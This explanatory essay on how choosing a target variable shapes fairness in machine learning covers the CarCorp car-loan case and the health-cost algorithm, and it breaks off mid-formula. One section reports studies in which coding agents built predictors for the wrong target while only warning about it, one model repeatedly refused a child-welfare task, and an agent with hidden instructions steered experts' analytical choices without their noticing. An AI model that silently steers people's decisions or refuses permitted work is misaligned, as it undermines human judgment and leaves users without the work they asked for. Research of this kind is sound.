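# Problem formulation as a value-laden choice in machine learning

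## What the argument claims, and the terms it uses

Problem formulation is the part of a machine-learning project in which people turn a high-level goal into a task they can train a model on and decide how to use the model's predictions. A bank wants to know which borrowers will repay, and a hospital wants to know which patients need extra care, but a model can predict neither until someone chooses a measurable outcome to represent it. In *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019), Samir Passi and Solon Barocas, two information scientists at Cornell University, argued that this step settles ethical questions before there is a finished model whose fairness anyone could test.

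### From "good employee" to a sales figure

The opening example is an employer who wants a model to help choose sales staff. The usual method is supervised learning, which needs past cases with known outcomes. The employer's data scientists gather old job applications and a record of how each hire turned out. A training procedure then adjusts the model until its output for each old application comes close to the recorded outcome. Given a new application, the model predicts the same kind of outcome, based on how similar applicants fared.

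The difficulty is in defining "how things turned out". The employer wants good employees, but the personnel database doesn't record which employees are good. Perhaps "good" means personable, but then somebody has to define and measure that. Sales figures are much easier to monitor, so the employer may decide that a good employee is the applicant with the highest predicted sales. The hiring problem then becomes one of predicting sales.

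The target variable is the outcome that a team trains a model to predict, here sales. A label is the recorded value of that variable for one case. If an employee sold $400,000 worth of goods last year, that figure is the employee's label. Sales are also a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of one that nobody can observe directly. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) include in problem formulation the choice of inputs and of whom to make predictions about, as well as the choice of target. For instance, a school district that wants to predict which pupils will fail to graduate must decide whether to run the model on seventh, ninth or eleventh graders.

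Once a model exists, people can check it with a fairness metric, a number that compares its decisions or errors across groups. One such metric compares the share of women whom the model recommends with the share of men. Another compares how often it wrongly passes over suitable candidates in each group. A lot of practical work on fairness starts at this point, and Black and colleagues complain that it often goes no further than enforcing a somewhat arbitrary metric on a system engineers have already built. Their literature search returned about 1,000 papers, mostly from 2018 to 2022, of which roughly 300 dealt with a particular stage of building a model. Most of that work focused on statistical modeling, and problem formulation was among the stages researchers had neglected.

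### The thesis

Passi and Barocas claim that whether a project is fair often depends as much on how people formulate the problem, above all on what they choose to predict, as on any property of the finished model.

The word "often" allows for projects whose target nobody disputes and whose problems come from elsewhere. "As much as" allows that fairness metrics still matter, but the comparison can't be measured because there is no common scale for weighing a bad target against a bad model. The most direct support would come from cases in which a team keeps the goal, changes the target, and finds that different people benefit. Black and colleagues cite one from tax enforcement. To select people for audit, a tax authority can train a model to predict how many dollars each person misreported, or whether that sum exceeds some amount. Both are reasonable ways to look for tax noncompliance, and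 switching between them greatly changes who gets audited.

The thesis also places ethical weight on the choice of goal, as a case from college admissions shows. Some American universities use data mining to find the smallest discount that will persuade each applicant to enroll. A $20,000 scholarship could cover full tuition for one poor student. If a university instead splits it into four $5,000 scholarships for wealthier students who would otherwise go elsewhere, each of them pays the remaining $15,000 a year, and the university collects an extra $240,000 over four years. Peter Danielson, a critic whom Passi and Barocas discuss, holds that the technology itself pushes universities toward such schemes. Jack Cook, another critic they discuss, blames the goal, because the same tools would have produced a different result if the university had sought the most diverse class that would reach a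 given graduation rate.

Passi and Barocas think that the two positions are compatible and that both overlook the important decisions, which are the ones that turn a goal into a model. To turn "recruit good students" into a working model, somebody had to decide what student quality meant, how to trade it against cost and diversity, and what to do with the predictions. A critic who looks only at the stated goal, or only at the software, will miss those decisions.

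One can accept this argument and still favor formalizing goals. Barocas (2019) points out in his lecture slides, *How Machines Learn to Discriminate*, that translating a goal into a formal problem can bring a project's beliefs, values and goals into the open, where people can argue about them. An employer who has never said what "good" means may have been hiring for years on a worse definition than the formal one.

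### Three routes from target to unfairness

Passi and Barocas use three mechanisms from an earlier law review article, Barocas and Selbst's *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), to explain how the choice of a target can disadvantage people. American discrimination law distinguishes disparate impact from disparate treatment. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a practice that looks neutral disadvantages a protected group more than others.

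If high sales figures are more common in one group than in another, a model that predicts sales perfectly will favor the first group. That alone is not illegal, because the employer may have a sound reason to care about sales. But an employer could also choose a target because it tracks race or gender, and the intent would be hard to prove because the target looks neutral. Or the employer could overlook another target that serves the business equally well and excludes fewer people, in which case the harm was avoidable.

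Searches for such alternatives do happen, though not always among targets. Black and colleagues describe a 2020 agreement under which the lender Upstart, the civil rights organization NAACP and the law firm Relman Colfax examined Upstart's lending model. The investigators found a legally relevant gap in selection rates between Black and white applicants. They then tried many combinations of input features and found a less discriminatory model that was somewhat less accurate, but by then Upstart had updated its own model. Black and colleagues suspect that a search across every stage of the design would have worked better and taken less time, which is plausible but untested.

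**The records are less accurate for some groups.** Police forces and courts use models that predict crime from arrest data. Arrests are a racially biased record of who commits crimes, and a model trained on them reproduces the bias. The bias is hard to detect because developers normally test a model on held-back cases from the same records, so the test score measures how well the model predicts the recorded label rather than the real outcome.

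**The outcome is harder to predict for some groups.** Even when the labels are accurate, the available inputs may be more informative for one group than for another. The model then makes more errors about the second group, and a different target might have narrowed the gap. An ordinary fairness metric can detect these errors because the predictions don't match the labels.

An invented example shows how the second route can go completely unnoticed. In each of two groups of 100 people, 40 need some service. The agency's records list 36 of these people in group A, 20 in group B, and nobody else. A team trains a model on these records, and the model reproduces them exactly.

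| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People in need | 40 | 40 |
| People whom the records mark as in need | 36 | 20 |
| People whom the model flags | 36 | 20 |
| Errors, tested against the records | 0 | 0 |
| People in need whom the model misses | 4 | 20 |
| Share of the needy whom the model finds | 90% | 50% |

Every metric that compares error rates will show the groups as equal, because all the error rates are zero. Passi and Barocas say that this kind of bias does not show up in performance metrics, and they are right about error rates. A metric that compares selection rates would show a gap, because the model flags 36% of group A and 20% of group B. But anyone who trusts the records will take that gap for a real difference in need.

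Forcing the two rates to match would not help much either. The model would have to flag 16 more people in group B, and the records don't show which of them need the service. Of the 80 unflagged people in that group, 20 are in need, so a random 16 would include about 4 who need the service and 12 who do not. The share of needy people in group B whom the model finds would rise from 50% to 60%. Calculating the 90% and 50% figures requires measuring need independently of the records, as researchers later did with a health-care algorithm that predicted cost.

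### Where the idea came from

Statisticians worried about problem formulation long before anyone linked it to fairness. In *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* (Hand, 1994), a paper read to the Royal Statistical Society in December 1993, David Hand complained that his colleagues used familiar techniques without asking what the client wanted to know. He called the result, a right answer to the wrong question, an error of the third kind.

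In one of Hand's examples, two researchers compare the efficiency of two types of car. The first uses miles per gallon. The two cars of type 1 run for 1 and 4 miles per gallon, an average of 2.5, and both cars of type 2 run for 2, so type 1 looks more efficient. The second researcher measures the same cars in gallons per mile. Type 1 uses 1 and 0.25, an average of 0.625, and type 2 uses 0.5, so type 2 looks more efficient. Both calculations are correct, but "efficiency" has no adequate definition of its own, so each researcher has used a proxy, and the two proxies rank the cars differently. Hand suggests that drivers usually want to know how much fuel a given trip will take, which favors gallons per mile. That answer comes from the purpose of the comparison, and further measurement of the cars would not have supplied it.

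Data miners met the same problem in industry. Early writers on knowledge discovery in databases, a field that took shape around 1990, treated running a learning algorithm as one step in a longer process and warned that formulating the problem could take a large part of the effort. The most widely adopted guide to the process, *CRISP-DM 1.0* (Chapman, Clinton and colleagues, 2000), came from a consortium that included DaimlerChrysler and the software company SPSS. It divides a project into six phases. In the first, "business understanding", the analyst learns what the client wants and converts it into a data-mining problem. Chapman and colleagues warn, much as Hand had, that analysts who neglect this phase may spend great effort on right answers to wrong questions.

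Data-mining guides mainly offer an example of how to convert a business goal into a data-mining goal. The business goal is to increase catalog sales to existing customers, and the data-mining goal is to predict how many widgets a customer will buy, given past purchases, demographic details and the price. But a customer who would have bought ten widgets anyway scores high on that prediction and adds nothing to the increase in sales. The example supports Passi and Barocas's claim that the conversion step is severely underspecified. Practitioners had a name for the step and knew that it mattered, but they often described doing it as an art.

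The lecture slides *Fairness in Machine Learning (or Fairness by Design)* (2016) brought the older worry into the debate about discrimination. They list two concerns about the choice of a target variable: Hand's error, listed as "Type III error", and construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is meant to capture.

### Three readings of "value-laden"

Calling problem formulation value-laden can mean several things, and an argument for one of them may not support the others. The philosopher Zina Ward separates four senses of the term in *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?* and shows that some disputes about values in science are only apparent, because the two sides use the term differently. Three readings matter for the choice of a target variable.

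On one reading, a choice is value-laden if its options have different ethical consequences. Ward's example is a team of meteorologists whose storm-surge model guides evacuation orders. Their modeling choices affect human lives, whatever they had in mind. Likewise, different people may get job offers if a hiring model predicts sales rather than customer satisfaction.

On another reading, evidence does not settle the choice. No amount of sales data can establish that selling a lot makes someone a good employee. Black and colleagues saw how easily people lose sight of this when one of them gave a classroom exercise to 37 graduate students, all of whom had taken a machine-learning course. In a group working on organ transplants, some students described the task as deciding who should receive an organ, and others as predicting who would receive one at a given hospital. Only the second question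 can be answered from hospital records. But once an employer has defined "good", which available measure best matches that definition is partly a factual question, just as Hand's puzzle can be resolved for a driver with a particular trip in mind. Evidence therefore settles less of the choice when the goal is vaguer.

The remaining reading is about motives, and holds that the people who choose act on their own moral or political values. It can be false while the other two are true. Suppose an employer cannot decide between predicting sales and predicting how long people stay, and tosses a coin. The employer's values did not determine the choice, yet some applicants will lose a job offer because of how the coin landed. Ward similarly argues that scientists who choose at random can answer a claim about their motives, but that their choice still affects the world.

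Passi and Barocas need the first two readings. If every candidate target led to the same decisions about the same people, nobody would have reason to care which one a team chose. And if the facts singled out one target, choosing another would be a technical mistake. They do not need the claim about motives, though it is easy to make it by accident. Ratti (2026), in *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, calls technical choices in machine learning value-laden because they promote characteristics that the builders find desirable, and he counts cognitive values, such as predictive power and data quality, as well as moral ones. By that standard, a data scientist who prefers a target because the model predicts it more accurately has made a value-laden choice without considering morality. Passi and Barocas found something close to this in their fieldwork on a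 car-loan project. The staff never explicitly debated the ethics of what they were building, and business requirements and the available data shaped the problem far more than anyone's moral commitments did.

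## How a target gets chosen: a car-loan project and language models

Passi and Barocas draw their evidence from fieldwork at a multi-billion-dollar American e-commerce and media company, which they call DataVector to keep it anonymous. DataVector owned smaller companies in fields such as health and cars, and a central team of eight to eleven people did data science for them. One of the two researchers worked at DataVector as a data scientist from June to November 2017, led two of the team's projects, took part in many others, conducted over 50 interviews with data scientists, analysts, managers and executives, and wrote more than 400 pages of field notes. They chose to publish the case of a project at a subsidiary they call CarCorp because problem formulation was especially easy to see there.

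### What counts as a good lead

CarCorp sold leads to car dealers. Each lead was a record of someone who wanted a car loan but had a low credit score (roughly 300 to 600) or little credit history. It listed details such as the person's address, job and mortgage, and a dealer who bought it could contact the person with an offer. CarCorp's project manager wanted to "improve the quality" of the leads so that dealers would keep paying for them.

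The staff disagreed about what made a lead good. Some thought it depended on the person's salary, others on whether the dealer had the right car in stock. Everyone on the business side agreed that a good lead brought the dealer business, and they narrowed this to whether the dealer could finance the person. Dealers had different approval rules, so a person one dealer rejected might get a loan from another. The task became matching each lead with the dealer most likely to finance that person.

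A matching model has to learn from dealers' past decisions. CarCorp had processed close to two million leads in 2017 alone, but dealers had little incentive to report which ones they had approved, and few did. The data scientists declared matching impossible without those records and told the business team to start collecting them. Meanwhile, both teams looked for something they could predict with the data they already had.

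The analysts turned to credit scores, which strongly influence dealers' decisions. CarCorp could not obtain exact scores because the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a person's consent, and people had no reason to give it to a company that made no loans. But CarCorp did have approximate score ranges for about 10% of its leads, from affiliates and other lead sellers. Adding these ranges improved the analysts' predictions of who could get financing. Their new plan was to train a model on that 10% and use it to predict the ranges for everyone else.

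The suppliers divided the scale at different points. One might use 476–525 where another used 451–500, so the ranges could not serve directly as labels. According to market research and word of mouth in the trade, approval became much more likely above a score of 500, which seemed to solve the problem. The team therefore stopped trying to predict ranges and predicted only whether a score was above or below 500. The overlap between 376–425 and 401–450 no longer mattered, since both ranges were below 500.

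The range 476–525 was still a problem because it contained people on both sides of the line. Many leads fell into it, and mistakes about them mattered most. The data scientist tried many ways to separate the two groups, but the models did little better than chance. Free tax statistics by zip code didn't help. The credit bureau Experian sold richer data, but he couldn't tell whether it would be useful without buying it, and the team decided not to. Two months later the company halted the project.

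By then a credit score above 500 stood in for a dealer's decision, which stood in for whether a person could get financing, which stood in for the quality of a lead. Passi and Barocas call this a chain of proxies. The business analyst's explanation of the failure shows how completely credit scores had replaced lead quality as the target. He said that people have bad credit for thousands of reasons, and that CarCorp's data could not capture them. That explains why low scores are hard to tell apart, but the project's original question was which leads were worth a dealer's money.

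### Matching people to dealers, or dividing them at 500

The two versions of the task would have treated loan applicants differently. Suppose one dealer regularly lends to people with scores around 480 if they have held a job for five years. A matching model could learn this and send such people to that dealer, while a cut-off at 500 would reject them. Suppose another dealer has long refused people from a certain neighborhood, even those with scores of 550. The matching model would learn this too and stop sending them to that dealer, while the cut-off would keep sending them.

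Passi and Barocas draw the same contrast in general terms. Matching gives nearly every applicant some chance because it sends even weak leads to the dealer most likely to accept them, but it also caters to the preferences and biases in dealers' past decisions. The cut-off excludes everyone below 500, yet it may push dealers to consider people they would not normally finance. Someone who mainly wants to widen access to loans will prefer matching, while the cut-off may appeal to someone more concerned with weakening dealers' biases. Passi and Barocas decline to say which concern is more serious.

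The size of either effect is unknown. CarCorp's data scientist believed that dealers refused the deal when a score was below 500, in which case matching would have done little for those applicants. The argument for the cut-off works only if dealers would lend to unfamiliar people and credit scores are less biased than dealers. Passi and Barocas had no data on these points. Because CarCorp never deployed a model, they had to reason about the effects on applicants without measuring them.

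Of the three readings of "value-laden", the case best supports the one in which evidence does not settle the choice. More data on dealers could have shown who gets financed, but not whether access matters more than bias. The case gives weaker support to the reading about ethical consequences, which are hypothetical here. It gives no support to the reading about motives, since the staff never debated the ethics and gave up matching because they lacked the records for it. None of the definitions of quality that Passi and Barocas report includes whether the loan would be good for the borrower, which is unsurprising given that the dealers were the customers.

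This is still one project at one company. Passi and Barocas say they saw similar dynamics in several others, but they don't describe them.

Wider evidence comes from Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, who interviewed 15 data scientists, eight in education and seven in health care. The participants described how they had arrived at targets in past projects and then worked through a hypothetical one. They weighed five criteria:

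- construct validity
- simplicity
- predictability, or how well a model can predict the target
- portability, or how well the target carries over to other settings
- the resources it requires

When a candidate failed on one of these, they reformulated the problem and tried again. One strategy, swapping, replaced the target with another. Another, composing, combined several outcomes into a single target to cover more of what they wanted. Sometimes no strategy was good enough for the data they had, and they abandoned the project. "Bricolage" is the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss's word for making do with the materials at hand.

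CarCorp fits this description well. Dealers' decisions were the more valid target but required records the company didn't have. The team swapped them for credit scores and simplified the scores to a yes-or-no question, but the new target was then not predictable enough. Guerdan and colleagues themselves classify the change as swapping, although they say the fieldwork lasted eighteen months and the original paper says six. Fairness is not a separate criterion on their list, though a data scientist might consider it under validity. The omission suggests that the team Passi and Barocas studied was not unusually thoughtless.

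### Asking a language model to build the predictor

Analysts now give some of this work to coding agents, AI systems that read files and write and run code. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) cites a survey from early 2026 in which 20% of quantitative social scientists, and 39% of economists, regularly used them. An analyst who asks for "a model that predicts risk" may leave the agent to decide which risk to predict.

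In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic on one source of wrong targets, decision dependency, in which past decisions have changed the recorded outcomes. Their main example is a child-welfare hotline. When someone calls about a child, a worker either screens the case in, which leads to an investigation and perhaps services for the family, or screens it out. The recorded outcome is whether someone refers the child again within six months. The worker needs to know how likely another referral is if the agency does nothing, but many of the children in the records received help.

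Here is an invented example with two groups of 100 children. Within each group, all the children look the same on paper.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Children screened in | 80 | 20 |
| Of these, referred again | 8 | 2 |
| Children screened out | 20 | 80 |
| Of these, referred again | 10 | 24 |
| Referral rate in the whole group | 18% | 26% |
| Referral rate among those screened out | 50% | 30% |

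A model trained on all the records will rate group B as riskier, at 26% compared with 18% for group A. Without help, though, group A is in more danger, at 50% compared with 30% for group B. Group A's overall rate is low because the agency helped most of the children in that group. If workers trusted the model, they would start turning away the children who had benefited most.

In Zhang and Coston's notation, X stands for what the agency knows about a child, Y for the recorded outcome, and Y(0) for the outcome the child would have if screened out. The naive model estimates E[Y | X], the average recorded outcome among children with the same X. The worker needs E[Y(0) | X], their average outcome without intervention. Let T be 0 for a child whom workers screened out and 1 for a child whom they screened in. Then

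E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y(0) | X, T = 0] = E[Y | X, T = 0].

The first step assumes that, among children with the same X, the screening decision was unrelated to how they would have fared without help. The second step holds because a screened-out child's recorded outcome is the outcome without help. So the simplest remedy is to train only on screened-out children, provided that there are some for every X the model will be used on. A second is to train on everyone, with T as an input, and set T to 0 when making predictions. A third is to give more weight to screened-out children of a kind that workers rarely screened out, so that each of the 20 in group A would count five times.

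All three remedies fail if workers acted on information missing from the records. If a worker screened in the children whose callers sounded most frightened, the screened-out children were safer than they appear from their records, and the 50% figure is too low.

The other two domains have the same structure. A health system wants to predict what patients would cost if they were not enrolled in a program of extra care, and an employment service wants to predict what people would earn without job training. Each request described the problem, explained the columns, showed ten rows of data and asked for Python code. The prompt had seven versions, ranging from no guidance to a full specification of the target, the assumption and the procedure. With two versions of the child-welfare data and 30 repetitions of each request, there were 9,240 responses. Another language model judged whether the code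 used one of the three remedies, and in the main check on the newer models it agreed with an author in 104 of 105 cases.

The table shows how often the code used the intended target. "Setting described" means the prompt explained in plain words how the intervention affects outcomes and when people would use the predictions, without naming the target.

| | Child welfare | Health care | Employment |
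|---|---|---|---|
| Six older models, no guidance | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Five newer models, no guidance | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Six older models, setting described | 51% | 57% | 51% |
| Five newer models, setting described | 100% | 99% | 99% |

With the setting described, the newer models succeeded in 448 of 450 responses. They evidently had the statistical knowledge but applied it only when the prompt pointed to the problem. Without guidance, the models did best on employment. Zhang and Coston suspect this is because the employment dataset is famous in research on causal effects and so may have been in the models' training data. The 2% in health care is probably less bad than it looks, because fewer than 1% of the patients in that data were in the program. For most kinds of patient, the recorded cost and the cost without enrollment would therefore be nearly the same.

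The newer models often mentioned the problem without fixing it. In 57% of the unguided child-welfare responses, the explanation included the fact that screening affects outcomes, but the code still trained on the wrong quantity. Of those 86 responses, 63 warned that the code did not estimate risk without intervention. An analyst can fix the model after reading that warning, but will miss the problem if they only run the code. Responses were worse at stating what the remedy depends on. When the prompt told the newer models to train only on untreated cases, just 21% of responses named any of the assumptions that justify doing so.

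The experiment measures validity, because Zhang and Coston decided in advance what the right target was. It leaves out the choice of target, which their employment case illustrates. They suppose that the service wants to help the people with the lowest expected earnings without training, but note that it could also give priority to those who would gain most. Suppose one jobseeker would earn $8,000 without training and $9,000 with it, and another would earn $12,000 without it and $18,000 with it. The first is worse off, but the second would gain six times as much. No statistical procedure can determine whom to train, yet code that predicted the gain would count as a failure in this experiment. The requests also specified the outcome column, so a response could get full marks in health care while predicting cost, which Zhang and Coston call an imperfect proxy for health need.

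Some responses raised ethical objections. In the child-welfare domain, the older models declined to build the predictor 44 times, and 43 of those refusals came from one OpenAI model.

Even a precisely defined target leaves other choices to make. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) gave AI agents the same data, hypothesis and definition of the quantity to estimate, and the agents reached opposite conclusions because they chose different control variables and regression methods. Those agents were testing hypotheses, not building predictors, but the result suggests that the choice of target is not the only one that matters.

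### When the agent favors an outcome measure

People who work with an agent can still overrule it. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the agent writes the code while the expert decides what to measure. Both it and the full paper, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin's *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, report a randomized experiment that tested this assumption. Fifty specialists in causal analysis used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to evaluate an advisory program for a fictional farming cooperative, and then recommended whether to expand or end the program.

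They made four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. One was the outcome measure, which *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes as a choice between crop yield per hectare and yield per operating cost. One measure can rise while the other falls. If a farm goes from 5 tonnes per hectare at a cost of $1,000 to 6 tonnes at $1,500, its yield per hectare rises by 20%, but its yield per $1,000 falls from 5 tonnes to 4.

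Unknown to the participants, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor in each decision. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for that option and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants went along with the agent in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. For the choice of outcome measure alone, Zhang and Coston report 92%.

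Both options were reasonable in each case, so following the agent was never a mistake. But the coin flips that set the agent's preferences affected the advice the cooperative would have received. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the final recommendations from those preferences alone, against 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. So a choice of target can have consequences that nobody's values determined, as at CarCorp, where missing dealer records influenced the choice as the coin flips did here.

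The trial has weaknesses. The cooperative was invented and the task took about an hour, so participants had less reason to resist than they would in their own work. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German news report on the trial, adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 of the 50 participants had started. The late registration is unlikely to explain an effect this large.

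Afterwards, most participants correctly remembered what they had decided. When they explained why, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. This complicates research on how people choose targets, because interview studies such as Guerdan and colleagues' rely on practitioners' own accounts of their reasons.

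## Health-care cost as a stand-in for medical need

A case from American health care has real scores and measurable effects on people, which the CarCorp case lacked. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial algorithm that health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management". These programs give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary-care appointments. They are expensive, so places are limited. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this kind to roughly 200 million Americans a year.

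Ideally, a hospital would enroll the patients who would benefit most from the program. Identifying them is a hard causal problem, because it requires knowing how each patient would fare with and without the program. Health systems simplify the problem by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The developers simplified it further by training the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical spending in the coming year. Its inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrollment if their scores were above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

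### Equal scores, unequal health

Obermeyer and colleagues had records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. They compared patients with the same score. If R is the score and Y is an outcome that the score should track, an unbiased score satisfies

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White].

Black and White patients with equal scores should have the same outcome Y on average. Whether the algorithm meets this standard depends on which outcome is chosen as Y.

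At the same risk score, Black and White patients had similar later health-care costs, but Black patients were in worse health. At the 97th percentile of risk scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than White patients with equal scores. Later costs at the median score were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

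Both results hold because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that come with poverty, such as transport and child care, and to discrimination and distrust in dealings with doctors. Black patients had fewer specialist visits and planned operations but more emergency care and dialysis.

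Suppose two patients have the same illnesses, but next year the White patient's care will cost $12,000 and the Black patient's $10,200. A model that predicts both figures perfectly will rank the White patient higher. A Black patient has to be sicker to get the same score, and more accurate predictions of cost won't change that. The unfairness arises because the model uses spending as a record of need, and that record is less accurate for one group.

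Checking selection rates would also have been misleading. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic threshold. Roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of White patients were therefore above it, so an auditor who looked only at these rates might have concluded that the algorithm favored Black patients.

To estimate the size of the disparity, the researchers simulated its removal. They replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This is the study's best-known result, but it isn't a forecast of what a better model would achieve, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which no model knows in advance, and never gave a place to a sicker White patient from below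 the threshold.

### Changing only the target

In a more realistic test, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way on the same patients, each to predict a different target. One predicted total cost, another predicted avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third predicted the number of chronic conditions that would flare up during the year. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model ranked highest in data held back from training.

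| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Obermeyer and colleagues describe the models' performance as "notably similar". This slightly overstates the similarity, since the patients selected by the cost model account for over a third more spending than those selected by the chronic-conditions model. But the Black share of selected patients changes far more, nearly doubling from the cost model to the chronic-conditions model. Like the tax-audit case, this is direct evidence for Passi and Barocas's thesis. Obermeyer told Inverse that choices like what to predict "feel technical and small".

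Doctors did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random enrollment at the same rate within each band of scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test. If doctors had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions within each band, the share would have been 26.9%.

The researchers then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on its own national data from about 3.7 million patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced the target with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. An article by Chicago Booth, where one of the researchers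 teaches, gives the reduction as 86%, but the paper reports 84%, which matches its counts.

The paper reports a plan to build this change into a future version of the product, but doesn't report that any hospital had used it. The original product's use of cost was not unusual. When the Society of Actuaries evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms of this type in 2016, it judged their accuracy by how well they predicted cost. The real records are private, so outside researchers trying to repeat the study have had to use a synthetic copy that Obermeyer and colleagues released. In a 2023 reanalysis of that copy, the Black share of the top 3% again varied by more than ten percentage points between targets.

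### Was it only a measurement error?

Someone could accept all these numbers and still deny that the choice of cost was value-laden. They could argue that the developers wanted to measure need but used a bad measure, and that a better one removed most of the problem. On this view, the choice was like picking a faulty thermometer, which can also lead to the wrong treatment but is not usually a moral question.

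Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, provide terms for this objection. They distinguish a construct, a concept that cannot be observed directly, from its operationalization, the procedure that turns it into a number. Need is a construct, and predicted cost is one way to operationalize it. They argue that many harms from computer systems come from a mismatch between a construct and its operationalization.

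As a measure of medical need, spending is weak in construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven aspects and find that cost falls short on four. They also give an example of an unreliable measure, a model of teacher effectiveness that gave a New York teacher, Tim Clifford, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Medical spending doesn't have this problem, since insurers record it carefully.

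| Aspect | Question | Cost as a measure of need |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole concept and nothing else? | It reflects access to care as well as health |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up some other concept by accident? | It varies with race in ways that health does not explain |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that are not part of it? | Black and White patients with equal predicted costs differ in health |
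| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Sicker Black patients lose places to healthier White patients |

The other three aspects concern whether the results look plausible, whether they agree with established measures, and whether they support known hypotheses. Cost looks plausible as a measure of need because sicker people usually cost more, which helps explain why a whole industry adopted it. Ordinary tests on held-out cases would not have revealed the problem either.

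Jacobs and Wallach also distinguish disputes over how to measure an agreed concept, which are about measurement, from disputes over which concept to measure, which are about values. They note that "patient benefit" might be contested, but say that these programs state clearly what they mean by it: the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. This seems to favor the objection, because on that reading cost was just a bad measure of an agreed concept.

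Calling a target an error assumes a purpose for the program, and more patient data can't determine what that purpose should be. Cost is a poor target for a program meant to treat the sickest patients but a sound one for a program meant to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues call cost a reasonable target because the programs aim at least partly to reduce spending. In their experiment, each model was best at finding what it was trained to find. A hospital looking for its most expensive patients should therefore prefer the cost model, and one looking for its sickest should prefer the chronic-conditions model.

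This reply is correct, but it doesn't justify the algorithm the hospital used. The algorithm's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, and cost was the wrong proxy for that goal.

Total cost is also a weaker target for saving money than the reply implies. Care programs save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they tend to increase spending on primary care and help at home. Someone who takes an expensive drug for life will have high costs that extra nursing can't reduce. A hospital that cared only about its budget would therefore do better to predict avoidable cost, and switching to that target raised the Black share from 14.1% to 21.0%. So a large part of the disparity came from a target poorly suited to both saving money and finding the sickest patients. Only the further rise to 26.7% requires the hospital to put illness ahead of avoidable spending.

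Choosing health as the purpose still leaves value judgments to make, because health has many dimensions. Counting chronic conditions gives well-controlled high blood pressure the same weight as heart failure. Doctors can supply evidence about how much each condition shortens or restricts a life, but somebody has to decide how to weigh pain against disability or early death. Jacobs and Wallach wouldn't leave that decision to statisticians. Their test of consequential validity involves asking what kind of world people want to live in, so a measure can fail it on moral grounds. The objection is right that much of the harm was a correctable mistake, but deciding what counts as better measurement still involves values.

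### How many people does the choice affect?

When several targets are defensible, a hospital may want to know how many patients' places depend on which one it picks. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, worked out a way to count them. They assume that a hospital trains a separate model for each candidate target, puts the predictions on a common scale, and combines them into a weighted score:

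score(x) = α₁ŷ₁(x) + α₂ŷ₂(x) + … + α_Kŷ_K(x).

Here x is what the hospital knows about a patient, ŷ₁(x) is the prediction for the first target, and α₁ is its weight. The weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Using a single target means giving it a weight of 1 and the others 0. The hospital gives its κ places to the κ patients with the highest scores.

Take one place and two patients. Patient A scores 1.2 on cost and 0.3 on illness, and patient B scores 0.4 on cost and 0.9 on illness. If cost has weight w, illness has weight 1 − w, and the scores are

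A: 1.2w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.9w

B: 0.4w + 0.9(1 − w) = 0.9 − 0.5w.

A is ahead when 1.4w is more than 0.6, or when w is above about 0.43. Raising the weight on cost from 40% to 45% therefore moves the place from B to A, even though neither patient's health or expected spending has changed.

Multi-target ambiguity is the share of people who get a place under some weights but not under others. For n people, it is

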